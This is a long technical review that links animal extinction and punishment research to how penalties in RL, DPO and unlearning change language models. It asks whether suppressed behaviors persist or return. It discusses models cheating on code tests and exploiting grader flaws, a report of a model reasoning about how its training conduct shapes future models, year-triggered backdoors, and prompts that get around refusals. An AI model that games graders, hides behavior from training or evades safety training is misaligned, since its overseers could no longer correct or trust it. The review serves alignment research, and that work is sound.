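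Shahan and colleagues explain the result with the two signaling terms, an idea their theory takes from the context account. After sessions without food, a rat has learned that the absence of pellets means neither lever will produce food, which raises d₀. In the example with the interrupted treatment, raising d₀ from 1 to 10 while leaving d₁ at 1 reduces the predicted pressing from about 16 to 4 presses a minute. The revised theory, with five adjustable parameters, accounted for 94% of the variance in the experiment's 205 data points. But it predicted too little change between the two kinds of session for the 5-minute group and too much for the 30-minute group.

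The theory has had mixed results elsewhere. When people pressed buttons for points, larger cuts in the reward for the alternative response caused more resurgence, as the theory predicts. But alternating large and small rewards during treatment did not reduce resurgence overall, contrary to the theory's prediction.

The two accounts therefore no longer clearly conflict. Relative value explains why the size of the loss matters, and learning about signals explains why practice with the loss helps. Value alone can't explain why a rat responds more after moving to another box, since the move doesn't change its past rewards. In both accounts, the original learning survives the treatment.

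### Adding punishment to the treatment

Kuroda, Gilroy and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of punishing target response during extinction on resurgence and renewal*, tested whether adding shocks to extinction would make an old response less likely to return in zebrafish that had learned it for food. In the resurgence experiment, the old response stopped earning food while an alternative response earned it instead, and some of the fish also received shocks for the old response. In the renewal experiment, the fish went through extinction in a second context, with or without shocks, and then returned to the first.

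The shocks made the old response decline faster in both experiments. Punished fish later showed less resurgence but more renewal than fish that had only extinction. Kuroda and colleagues warn that the renewal result is hard to interpret because the groups were responding at different rates when extinction ended. They attribute the contrast to a difference between learning about the alternative reward and learning about a more general change of context.

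A simpler possibility is that the fish in the resurgence test were still in the place where they had received the shocks, so what they had learned about danger there still applied. Returning to the first context took fish away from that place. This would fit the renewal of punished lever pressing in rats, but it wouldn't explain why punished fish showed more renewal than the others, if that difference is real.

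Milder punishment may not reduce the return of an old behavior. In an experiment by Okouchi, people lost points for one sequence of two responses while they earned points for another. When the second sequence stopped earning points, the first returned about as strongly as it did in people who had never lost points for it. Okouchi describes earlier results with shocked rats as mixed.

### Three options in a softmax policy

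A network's policy resembles the choice equation in that the probability of each option also depends on the scores of the others. Suppose a model can respond to a request in three ways. The old behavior has a logit of 2.5, the replacement encouraged by training has a logit of 5.5, and a third option has a logit of 0. The exponentials of these logits are about 12.2, 244.7 and 1, so the old behavior has a probability of 12.2/257.9, or about 5%.

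Now suppose further training lowers the replacement's logit to 0 and leaves the others unchanged. The old behavior's probability rises to 12.2/14.2, or about 86%, even though it hasn't been rewarded and its logit hasn't increased. The old behavior's logit had never fallen much, and the behavior was rare only because the replacement's logit was much higher.

A second model could have the same 5% rate because training lowered the old behavior's logit to −2.25 and left the other two at 0. If the replacement's logit then fell by the same 5.5 points, the old behavior's probability would rise only to about 9%. Measuring only how often each model misbehaved would not distinguish the two, even though the first is far more prone to relapse.

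The example simplifies considerably by treating the three logits as independent. In a real network they depend on shared weights, so training that lowers one will usually move the others. Withdrawing a reward also may not lower the replacement's logit. An actor-critic method would lower it, but GRPO would change nothing if every sampled answer then scored 0.

The old behavior might not stay at 86% either. The model now samples it often, so if training continues and the grader still penalizes it, each penalty will lower its logit. A deployed model with fixed weights would not be corrected this way.

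## What does a negative advantage do to a policy?

A negative advantage makes the sampled answer less likely. Because probabilities must sum to 1, it also changes the probability of everything else the model could have written, and it can make some unpenalized answers less likely.

### One penalized sample

Suppose the model samples token y, which receives advantage A. The basic policy-gradient method moves the logits in the direction that increases A × log p_y fastest, where p_y is the probability of y. Under softmax, log p_y equals the logit of y minus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentials. Differentiating with respect to each logit gives two rules, in which η is the step size:

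change in z_y = η × A × (1 − p_y)

change in z_v = −η × A × p_v, for every other token v

When the advantage A is negative, the penalized token's logit falls in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and each other token's logit rises in proportion to that other token's own probability. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO follows the same direction, apart from two terms that keep training stable.

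Suppose a model chooses among three options with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and it samples the second, with an advantage of −1 and a step size of 1. The second logit falls by 0.7, the first rises by 0.6 and the third rises by 0.1. After the softmax, the probabilities are about 0.81, 0.11 and 0.08. The third option loses probability even though its logit rises, because an option gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials, which rises by 0.30.

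The result depends on which option receives the penalty:

| Penalized option | First option (was 0.60) | Second option (was 0.30) | Third option (was 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Second | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Third | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

Like the earlier resurgence example, these calculations ignore the network's shared weights, through which a penalty also affects similar answers and other prompts.

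### The squeezing effect

Penalizing one option squeezes probability into the option that was already most likely, which Ren and Sutherland (2024) call the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They prove for a simple softmax classifier that the penalized option always loses probability and the most likely of the others always gains. The remaining options can gain or lose probability.

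For a very small step, an unpenalized option gains probability exactly when its current probability is above S − p_y, where S is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the options and p_y is the probability of the penalized one. In the example, S is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. If the second option is penalized, the threshold is 0.46 − 0.30 = 0.16, so the third option, at 0.10, loses probability. If the most likely option is penalized, the threshold is never above zero, so no other option loses probability.

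The threshold is highest when one option dominates and the penalized option is already rare. Ren and Sutherland found the worst squeezing under these conditions. Suppose the probabilities are 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. A single penalty on the third option lowers its probability to about 0.001, but it also lowers the second option's to 0.008. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *SPS* that such a penalty mainly increases the sum by which softmax divides every exponential. This lowers nearly every probability except the dominant one.

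Ren and Sutherland tested their account with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of ready-made answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Over eight passes through the data, almost every kind of answer they tracked became less likely, including the preferred ones. To find where the probability had gone, they tracked the text made up of the model's most likely token at each position, and found that its log-probability rose from −113 to −63.

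Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured the same pattern in Pythia-410M, a small model. The log-probability of preferred answers fell by 11.9 and that of rejected answers by 26.4, while that of the most likely answer rose by 5.9. The gap between preferred and rejected answers, the usual measure of success, still widened.

The two papers disagree about the remedy. Ren and Sutherland first trained the model to imitate the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones, so that the rejected answers were no longer rare when the penalties began. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to those from ordinary training in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did in 60%. In Mouiche and Bahi's test, this extra step did not help the preferred answers, which fell by 12.2. Weakening the penalty on a rejected answer once it had become rare worked better for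 them. Preferred answers then gained slightly, and unrelated answers fell by between 1.4 and 3.9 instead of 27.6, but the gap between preferred and rejected answers grew by about 9 instead of 14.

Squeezing also occurs in reinforcement learning, though it should be milder than in DPO. Reinforcement learning penalizes the model's own samples, whereas DPO usually penalizes answers that someone else wrote, which the model may have been unlikely to produce. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave three small models a single GRPO update on one math question at a time and checked whether the correct answers became more likely. Many correct answers barely changed in likelihood, and some became less likely. The gains were usually much larger without the penalties on wrong answers.

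Softmax was only part of the cause. The answers marked wrong on these questions were often nearly right, or right but in the wrong format. GRPO penalizes every token of a wrong answer equally, so it penalizes the good steps along with the mistake. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) similarly concludes that, in models that use tools, wrong answers do the most damage when they resemble correct ones or when the model had given them a low probability.

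Deng and colleagues also found that dropping the penalties altogether reduced one model's average performance by 1.3%, so the penalties did more good than harm.

### Negative means below the baseline

A shock is usually aversive to a rat whatever its other options are. In policy-gradient training, a reward has no such fixed meaning. Averaged over everything the model might sample, the logit of option a changes by

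η × p_a × (r_a − r̄)

where r_a is the option's reward and r̄ is the average reward under the current policy. Suppose the three options from the example earn 0, −1 and 0. The average is −0.3, so the second logit falls by 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. If they earn 10, 9 and 10, the average is 9.7 and the second logit still falls by 0.21. Adding the same amount to every reward makes no difference on average, because it pushes every option equally and the probabilities must still add up to 1.

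A negative advantage means only that a sample scored below the baseline. A behavior can become rarer even if it always earns a positive reward, and one that often brings a penalty can become more common if the alternatives do worse.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an example of the second case. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint, and rewarded only correct answers. Even when only half the training hints were right, by the end of training the model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. Presumably its own calculations had been right less than half the time, so following hints would have scored above the baseline.

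Soubki and colleagues describe such changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The update multiplies each answer's probability by some factor, and the change in how common a trait is equals the covariance between that factor and the trait. A trait that tends to accompany penalized answers therefore becomes less common, even if it had nothing to do with the penalty.

A constant makes no difference to the average update, but it can change any single update, which depends on what the model happened to sample. A good baseline makes these updates less noisy. The claim also assumes that each answer receives the constant exactly once. If a model lost one point for every step it took, it would learn to finish sooner.

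### Training on mistakes alone

If penalties only lower what the model has done wrong, it isn't obvious that they could teach a model to do anything right. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training models on their wrong answers alone and discarding the correct ones. A second version did the reverse. For each problem the model sampled eight answers, and the final test measured how often it solved a problem with one attempt and with 256. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard set of math problems:

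| Training | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% |

Training on wrong answers alone worked about as well as GRPO on the first attempt and, unlike the other methods, did not change the results for 256 attempts. This may be because the softmax update for a penalized token shifts probability to the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already are, and a model that knows a lot of mathematics has good alternatives. In another experiment, Qwen3-4B solved 94.5% of the problems in its step-by-step "thinking" mode. Penalties alone raised its ordinary mode to 94.0%, so they seem to have brought out an ability the model already had.

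The two one-sided methods give different results, although in theory they should not. Every answer is either right or wrong, so lowering the probability of answering wrongly raises the probability of answering correctly by the same amount. The two objectives that Zhu and colleagues define differ only by a constant and have identical average gradients. The gap in the results must therefore come from the practical details of training, and the small number of samples is a likely cause. When a problem has many correct solutions and the model samples two of them, rewarding those two takes probability from the others, while penalizing a sampled mistake preserves more of the correct solutions.

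Penalizing mistakes only partly preserves this variety. Peng and colleagues tracked the most likely tokens during training and found that probability still concentrated, though more slowly, when the model learned only from wrong answers. They recommend an extra penalty only when the wrong token was the most likely one, because penalizing a lower-ranked token raises the probability of the top one.

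Like the punished rat, a penalized model has not learned what to do instead, so it shifts toward whatever it was already likely to write. If its next most likely answer is a different form of the same misconduct, the penalty makes that answer more common.

### When every answer earns the same reward

An experimenter can extinguish lever pressing by withholding food. Suppose a model has learned to exploit a flaw in its grader, and the developers try the same approach by scoring every answer 0. Under GRPO, identical scores produce no update, so the model would keep exploiting the flaw. A penalty for drifting from a reference policy could still change its behavior, but the missing reward would not cause that change.

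The habit declines only if the model sometimes samples an answer that scores better. This is closer to treatments that reward an alternative behavior than to extinction.

A learned baseline, such as a critic's estimate of the reward, behaves differently at first because it takes time to adjust. If it still predicts 1 when every answer starts to score 0, each sampled answer has an advantage of −1 and becomes less likely. The model samples its old habit most often, so one might expect that habit to decline, as the rat's does.

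On average, however, these penalties cancel out. Suppose the habit has a probability of 0.9 and the step size is 1. In 90% of cases the model samples the habit, and its logit falls by 0.1. In the other 10% the model samples something else, and the habit's logit rises by 0.9. The average change is zero because the critic's error is the same for every answer, so the rule about constants applies. The outdated baseline adds noise until the critic corrects its estimate, but it doesn't steadily weaken the habit. A critic that also scores unfinished answers can introduce bias, since some continuations lead to text whose value it has not yet revised.

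The simple actor-critic model of avoidance changed only the preference for the action taken, so a missing reward would have lowered the most frequent action most. The softmax policy gradient also raises the preferences for actions not taken, so it reduces a habit only if an alternative scores better.

### Rare behaviors are rarely penalized

A reward penalty acts on an answer only when the model samples it. If an unwanted answer has probability p and receives a one-point penalty, its logit falls by η × p × (1 − p) on average, where η is the learning rate. This decrease shrinks toward zero as p does.

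As an unwanted option becomes rarer, penalties take much longer to reduce it further. With two options and a step size of 1, lowering the unwanted one from 10% to 1% takes about 50 average updates. Going from 1% to 0.1% takes about 450, and the next tenfold reduction takes about 4,500. GRPO gives a rare failure an advantage that is larger in magnitude, but in groups of eight the limit is about −2.65, which a bad answer gets when the other seven are good. The model also still has to produce the bad answer before it can be penalized. If it does so once in 10,000 samples, only about one group in 1,250 will contain one.

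Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues demonstrated this in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), using a model small enough to allow an exact calculation. They had DistilGPT2 complete the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and rewarded it for completions that a toxicity classifier rated harmless. Standard reinforcement learning soon made offensive completions much rarer, but further training reduced them only slightly. Zhao and colleagues point out that a failure rate of one in a million still matters for a system that handles billions of requests.

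The same mechanism can eliminate good behavior. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which rewards for one solution make other valid solutions rarer, and penalties for mistakes then return probability to the dominant solution. Once the model no longer samples the alternatives, no reward can bring them back. Wang and colleagues call this collapse irreversible, which is true in practice when the number of samples is limited.

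Zhu and colleagues consider it a benefit that training stops changing the model once the model stops making a mistake. But this is a serious limit when the goal is to remove a learned motivation, because training stops acting on a behavior once it disappears from the training samples, even if the model would still show it elsewhere.

Punished animals also avoid further punishment by not responding. A few severe shocks can stop them responding completely, whereas a softmax policy always gives the punished behavior some probability.

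Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026) that the model occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its conduct during training would affect future models. Direct penalties act only on what a model samples, so they would miss an unwanted behavior that a model held back for such reasons.

A penalty for drifting from the reference policy gives training a definite end point. In theory, each answer's final probability is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by exp(reward ÷ w), where w is the weight of the penalty, then rescaled so that the total is 1. With a weight of 0.2, which Zhao and colleagues used for one of their models, scoring one point less than the other answers divides an answer's odds relative to them by about 148. Two answers with the same score keep their original relative odds.

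### Penalizing through the loss

Developers can instead add a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. They can then supply examples of the unwanted behavior at every step, however rarely the model would produce them. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which lowers the logarithm of each bad example's probability. The logarithm has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it, and the logit still falls by almost the full step when p is close to zero. In the two-option example, gradient ascent takes the unwanted option from 10% to below 0.01% in four steps, compared with about 5,000 for the reward penalty.

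Gradient ascent can also lower the probability of an unpenalized option further than a reward penalty normally would. If it penalizes the second of the three original options five times, the first ends up at 99.7%, the second at 0.007% and the third at 0.3%, even though the third began at 10% and was never penalized. With small steps, a reward penalty would move through the same probabilities on average, but it would slow down so much that training would normally end long before this point.

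*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that many gradient ascent methods reverse the sign of the learning rate, which loses the convergence guarantees of ordinary training. Some loss penalties, however, weaken on their own. One such penalty adds the probability of a bad answer to the loss, rather than the log probability, and has the same average effect as a reward penalty.

Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular information, shows the damage clearly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, applied gradient ascent to a small Llama model that had learned facts about a set of authors. When asked about the professions of one author's parents, the model kept repeating the word "always". This scored as perfect forgetting on automatic measures because the original answer had disappeared. Gradient ascent failed in a similar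 way in work by He and colleagues, where it nearly eliminated a model's correct answers along with its cheating.

A milder method, negative preference optimization (NPO), reduces the penalty as the answer becomes less likely. With its smoothing constant set to 0.5, the penalty falls to about 18% of its initial strength once the answer is 100 times less likely than it was. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, the original answer was that an author typically writes in English to reach a global audience. NPO lowered that answer's probability from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model then replied, "She mainly writes in English," which gives the same fact in different words.

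Li and colleagues attribute this to squeezing, since a paraphrase is often the most likely alternative. Ren and Sutherland had found that paraphrases of a rejected answer also became less likely, though more slowly than the answer itself. The two results are compatible. Shared weights make similar answers less likely together, while softmax makes the most likely alternative more likely, and either effect can be stronger. Li and colleagues got more thorough forgetting when they also penalized whichever answers were currently most likely under the model.

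*ReLearn* (2025) describes how one kind of failure can turn into the other. When training suppresses the most likely token, the second most likely takes its place and may still reveal the sensitive information. If training also suppresses the tokens that replace it, the probability spreads over random tokens. The first row of the three-option table shows a small version of this, where penalizing the leading option flattened the distribution.

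Zhao and colleagues combined the two kinds of penalty. They trained the main model with ordinary reinforcement learning and trained a second model to find bad answers that the main model was still relatively likely to give. A penalty in the loss then lowered the log-probability of those answers. In the test with two-token completions, offensive completions kept getting rarer after standard training had stalled, with almost no difference in average reward. With two larger models, of 135 million and about 1 billion parameters, the method generally balanced average performance against the rate of very bad answers better than standard training did, even though the main model received only half as many updates.

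These models are very small by current standards. Zhao and colleagues expect the search to be harder with a model that already misbehaves rarely, because the second model then has few examples to learn from. The method also depends on the reward model giving bad answers low scores, so neither penalty would apply to misconduct that scores well.

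## Does a penalty weaken the original motivation or add a separate inhibition?

Extinction might weaken the original association, as the Rescorla-Wagner rule implies, or leave it intact and add an inhibition, as Bouton proposes. Gradient descent can produce either change in a neural network, and often produces some of both. The softmax update determines how a penalty moves an output's logit, but the network computes that logit from many weights, some of which also affect its behavior in other situations. Whether the penalty weakens the original motivation or adds a separate inhibition depends on which weights change.

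### One penalty, two weights

Suppose a model that writes code can either cheat or do the task honestly, and the logit for honesty is always 0. It faces this choice in two contexts, A and B. Both contain a shared feature, such as a test that is hard to pass honestly. The feature has a strength of 1, and past reward for cheating has given it a weight of 2. Context B also has a feature of its own, such as a notice that someone will review the code. This feature has strength b, and its weight starts at 0. The logit for cheating is the sum of each feature's strength times its weight:

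logit in A = w_shared

logit in B = w_shared + b × w_B

Both logits start at 2, so the model cheats about 88% of the time in either context. Developers then penalize cheating only in B until the logit there falls to −3, so the model cheats in B about 5% of the time.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its feature. Multiplying that change by the feature's strength gives its effect on the logit, so the two features contribute to the total change of −5 in proportion to their squared strengths, 1 and b². The shared weight changes by −5/(1 + b²).

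| Strength of B's own feature | Shared weight after the penalties | Contribution of B's own feature | Cheating in B | Cheating in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no such feature) | −3 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | −0.5 | −2.5 | 5% | 38% |
| 2 | 1 | −4 | 5% | 73% |

Testing the model only in B would not distinguish these three cases. If B's own feature is twice as strong as the shared one, half of the original influence survives, and a separate inhibition hides it in B. If B has no feature of its own, the whole change falls on the shared weight, and the model also stops cheating in A, where nobody penalized it. If the two features are equally strong, the penalties slightly reverse the original influence and add an inhibition. The same arithmetic explains why the tone in the Rescorla-Wagner example kept half of its association when the rest of the change went to an unfamiliar box.

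How much a penalty weakens the motivation rather than inhibiting it therefore depends on which features distinguish the penalized situations from the others, how strong those features are, and how varied the penalized situations are. Suppose developers penalize cheating equally in ten contexts, each with its own feature of strength 2. Penalties in all ten contexts change the shared weight, while each feature's own weight changes only in its one context. The shared weight then falls to about −1.6, and cheating in A falls to 17% instead of 73%.

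The training algorithm also affects the split. Adam, a common method for training language models, rescales the updates so that every weight moves by about the same amount. The features then divide the change in proportion to their strengths rather than to the squares of those strengths. With a single penalized context and b at 2, cheating in A would fall to 58%.

Developers may be able to influence these features before applying any penalty. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) explores adding toxic text to the data a model first learns from. The hypothesis is that the model will then represent toxicity more separately from other concepts, which should make toxicity easier to suppress later without harming the rest of the model's writing. The results suggest that this gives a better trade-off between low toxicity and fluent text.

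### Behavior fades before representations do

The example assumes that the features stay fixed while their weights change. In a real network, training can also change the features, and an old behavior can't easily return if the network no longer represents what that behavior depended on. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured how long such representations last.

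Luo and colleagues used an artificial language so that they would know exactly what their model had learned. Each sentence has 16 tokens and comes from a tree with four levels of rules. Each rule replaces a symbol with a pair of symbols on the level below. Each of the 24 symbols at a level has six alternative rules, which work like synonyms, so the language has about 11 trillion valid sentences. After training a small transformer on the whole language, they fine-tuned it on sentences that used only three of the six rules for each symbol. They left out the other three, the "deleted" rules, without penalizing them.

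The deleted rules soon fell from half of the rules used in the model's own sentences to nearly none. Rules at the lowest level disappeared first, and each higher level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below. Higher-level rules have a weaker statistical connection to the next token, so each example gives a weaker signal to change them.

However, the model could still interpret the deleted rules. Luo and colleagues replaced a rule in the model's input with a deleted synonym and compared the network's internal activity before and after. The two patterns remained almost identical long after the model had stopped using the deleted rules, and separated only after orders of magnitude more training. Until then, the model could also read a context full of deleted rules and predict, almost as well as possible, a continuation that used the remaining ones.

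In another test, which resembled renewal, Luo and colleagues gave the model the first half of a sentence from the original language, which included the deleted rules, and let it write the rest. Its completions used almost none of the deleted rules, so returning to the old kind of context did not bring back the old behavior. The worked example suggests that this was because the model still represented a deleted rule and its synonyms as the same symbol. That left it little basis for distinguishing the old contexts from the new ones, so what it had learned in the new ones carried over.

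Luo and colleagues also show that, in a model with fixed features, the first update changes the logits in proportion to the squared strength of the features, as in the example. This is only approximately true of their transformer. In a simplified version whose features could not adapt, the lowest-level rules began to disappear as quickly as in the real network, but the higher-level rules took longer.

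### A steady push and a random drift

Luo and colleagues propose that the use of deleted rules and the representations of those rules decline for different reasons. The training examples push steadily against using the rules, but they push neither for nor against representing them. The representations eventually decay because each update also contains noise from the particular examples in the batch, and this noise accumulates.

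If the explanation is right, tripling the learning rate should make the behavior disappear three times sooner and the representations decay nine times sooner. Each Adam update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, η. If the updates all point the same way, the weight moves about η × t in t steps. If their directions are random, many of them cancel, and it moves only about η × √t. The number of steps needed to reach a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for the behavior, which is under a steady push, and to 1/η² for the representations, which drift randomly.

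Experiments with three learning rates matched both predictions. Late in training, the distance between the network's weights and their original values also grew with the square root of the number of steps, as expected from random drift.

In a second test, Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that training stopped pushing a token down once its logit was 8 below the highest one, which makes it about 3,000 times less likely than the top token. This removed most of the steady downward pressure, and the use of deleted rules leveled off at a small value instead of continuing to fall. The representations still decayed on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression of the behavior did not cause the decay.

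Ordinary training settings can change how long the representations last. Weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero, made them disappear sooner if it was strong enough. A pull toward the original weights delayed their loss and, when strong, prevented it. Neither setting changed how quickly the behavior disappeared. If reinforcement learning works similarly, long training on other tasks could eventually erase the representations behind a penalized behavior, even after the penalty had stopped having any effect. But that training would be just as likely to erase useful abilities that it didn't exercise.

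### Relearning before and after the slow change

Luo and colleagues also measured savings by resuming training on the full language from different points in the fine-tuning and counting the steps until the deleted rules had almost regained their original share. Before the representations decayed, the model relearned rules at the upper three levels faster than an untrained network learned them. After the decay, it had this advantage only at the top level.

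The lowest-level rules did not fit this pattern. An untrained network learned them in very few steps, whereas the fine-tuned model always took longer because it first had to overcome the suppression. Relearning at every level also began to slow while the representations were still intact, so slow relearning is weak evidence of removal here too. The comparison comes from a single training run.

Luo and colleagues found similar results in a bilingual model. They trained a 34-million-parameter model on passages that mixed English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French well before the hundredth step, but its internal representations of French began to deteriorate only after that. When training on both languages resumed at step 100, its French recovered almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more of English, relearning French took nearly as long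 as it did for a model that had only ever seen English. The results were the same for English and Turkish. In two larger code-writing models fine-tuned to use a particular formatting style, the delay between the change in output and the deterioration of internal representations appeared only in some cases.

None of these experiments used rewards or penalties. The models learned by imitating a narrower set of examples, and an ability outlasted the behavior. A model can still understand French without any remaining tendency to write it. In the artificial language, sentences built from deleted rules became less and less probable throughout the fine-tuning, so the tendency to produce them kept weakening. The study shows that a behavior can disappear long before the representations that support it, but it leaves open whether a motivation would last as long.

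### What preference training changes inside a model

Preference training is closer to punishment because it directly makes rejected answers less likely. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared the internals of GPT-2 medium, an early language model, before and after a form of preference training called DPO made it less toxic. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognize toxic comments from the model's internal activity, then looked for neurons whose output pointed in the direction the probe found. When active, these neurons made insults and obscenities more likely.

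DPO reduced the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but barely changed any of its weights, including those of the toxic neurons. Many small changes in earlier layers made these neurons less active by shifting their input. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons by ten, the score rose to 0.458.

This looks like a separate inhibition suppressing an intact tendency. But a tenfold increase is drastic, and it might make the model toxic even if DPO had worked mainly in some other way.

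Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, studied the effects of direct preference optimization (DPO) on GPT-2 medium and three newer models. They set the toxic neurons in each original model to the activity levels those neurons had after DPO. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts throughout the network. Some dampened neurons that promoted toxic words, and others boosted neurons that opposed them. Slightly under half of all neurons shifted toward toxicity, so the improvement was a net effect.

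Copying the shifts of every neuron that had moved away from toxicity came close to DPO's full effect in two models and exceeded it in the other two. The selection left out all the neurons that had moved toward toxicity, which makes this result less surprising. Still, DPO seems to have both weakened what promoted toxicity and strengthened what opposed it. Yang and colleagues infer from how small and widespread the shifts were that harmful abilities are "merely thinly masked". The models had learned toxic language by imitating web text, so the results may not extend to behavior learned through reward.

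In another experiment, training made toxicity harder to detect inside the model. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used DPO to cut toxic answers from 23% to 11% in a small Gemma model, with a text classifier choosing the preferred answers. New probes then trained on the model's activity scored 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a probe had chosen the preferred answers instead, the new probes scored 0.93. The results come from one noisy run, but they suggest that a penalty can change the internal representation of a behavior as well as its expression. More generally, penalties tied to visible signs of misconduct can change a model's visible behavior without changing the motivation behind it.

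### An added direction or a changed network?

If preference training mainly adds an inhibition, researchers should be able to locate it and move it to another model. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) describes preference training's effect as a change along a few internal directions, at least in some models. Copying middle-layer activity from a preference-trained model into the original model shifted the original toward preferred answers.

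Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, argue that DPO generally works this way, steering the network's activity along a few directions without rewriting its "internal beliefs". Part of the case for this is a simple identity, which *MetaSteer* (2026) sets out. When a model compares two possible next tokens, the difference between their log-probabilities is

h · (e₁ − e₂)

where h is the network's final internal state and e₁ and e₂ are the vectors it uses to score the two tokens. Moving h along e₁ − e₂ makes the first token more likely relative to the second. But another pair of tokens has another direction, so the identity doesn't show that DPO adds the same shift to every answer. *MetaSteer* also points out that a single direction can't represent behavior that depends on the context in arbitrary ways.

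The effect also depends on the training method. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared six methods on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. All six kept most of the original features. PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, left their arrangement largely unchanged, while GRPO made the difference between preferred and rejected answers easier to read from the network's activity. In two of the models, DPO rotated shared features and another method, ORPO, weakened them. ORPO also lowered one model's score on a general test from 6.33 to 2.12, so the weaker features might reflect broad damage rather than selective removal. The study measured features without altering them, so it doesn't show which changes caused the new behavior.

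Some of the context that controls an inhibition may be inside the answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training had mostly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens, where a refusal usually begins. Even models without safety training became much less harmful when the experimenters started their answers with a refusal. The beginning of an answer acts like context B in the worked example, and the original tendencies may remain fairly strong later in the answer.

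Refusal can also be the behavior that gets suppressed. *HARC* (2026) reports that, in certain layers, recognizing a harmful request and refusing it correspond to different internal directions. Some prompts that get around safety training might therefore suppress the refusal while the model still recognizes the request as harmful. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) examined models that had become less safe after training to reason at length. Removing components related to reasoning fully restored their safe behavior, so the newer training had masked the refusals without removing what produced them.

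In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model during reinforcement learning on mathematics, using the GRPO method. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into features that people can interpret, and followed the same features throughout training. Only about ten changed substantially, and the largest changes were close to the output. The features that became more active mostly concerned the layout of an answer, such as breaks between steps. Those that became less active concerned the problem's content, such as its units, and the text connecting one step to the next.

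Adding the strengthened features to the original model raised its share of correct answers in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after GRPO. GRPO had therefore mostly led the model to use features it already had. With much longer training, the share of correct answers in any format also rose, from 30% to 41%, so reinforcement learning can do more than increase the use of existing features. A similar experiment with penalties would restore the features that the penalties had weakened and check whether the unwanted behavior came back.

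## Do suppressed behaviors in language models return when the context changes?

Any user of a deployed model can change the context by writing a different prompt, without the access to the model's internal activity needed to restore weakened features by hand. A rat often resumes an extinguished or punished response as soon as it enters a different box. The closest test for a language model is to make a behavior rare on one kind of prompt, then check for it on another kind without further training.

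### Time and context in a fixed network

A stored model does not change with time, so it has no direct counterpart to spontaneous recovery. An old behavior might still reappear if developers later rewrite the model's instructions or connect it to new tools, but that would be a form of renewal because the input has changed. Even a date in the prompt can have this effect. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes models whose harmful behavior depended on the current year they were given.

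Some networks also have a short-term memory that changes as they process text. In *Attention as Conditioning*, Qiao (2025) analyzed linear attention, a variant of the softmax attention that most language models use to draw on earlier text. A linear-attention layer stores its associations in a single table of numbers, and one version updates this table by exactly the Rescorla-Wagner rule. In that version, extinction is unlearning rather than suppression, and presenting a cue without its outcome removed 97% of the learned response.

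Qiao proved that reading more text can't bring the response back if a single table stores the associations and the later items share no features with the cue. Results from 60 small trained networks were consistent with the proof. One type of two-layer network had seemed to recover about 8% of the original response, but the figure fell to 0.3% once Qiao compared the cue with one the network had never seen and tested only at text positions that training had covered. The result applies to what such networks learn while reading, not to what training stores in their weights.

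Renewal has a counterpart in language models, because a fixed model can receive inputs unlike those on which its behavior became rare. To count as renewal, the behavior should return without new training and be more common than in a model that never learned it. That comparison is necessary because some prompts ask for the behavior. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B refused every harmful request it was given, but it accepted 76% with an added instruction to accept such requests. The model may only have been following the instruction, so this isn't evidence that an old habit had returned.

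### Mixing harmful and harmless examples

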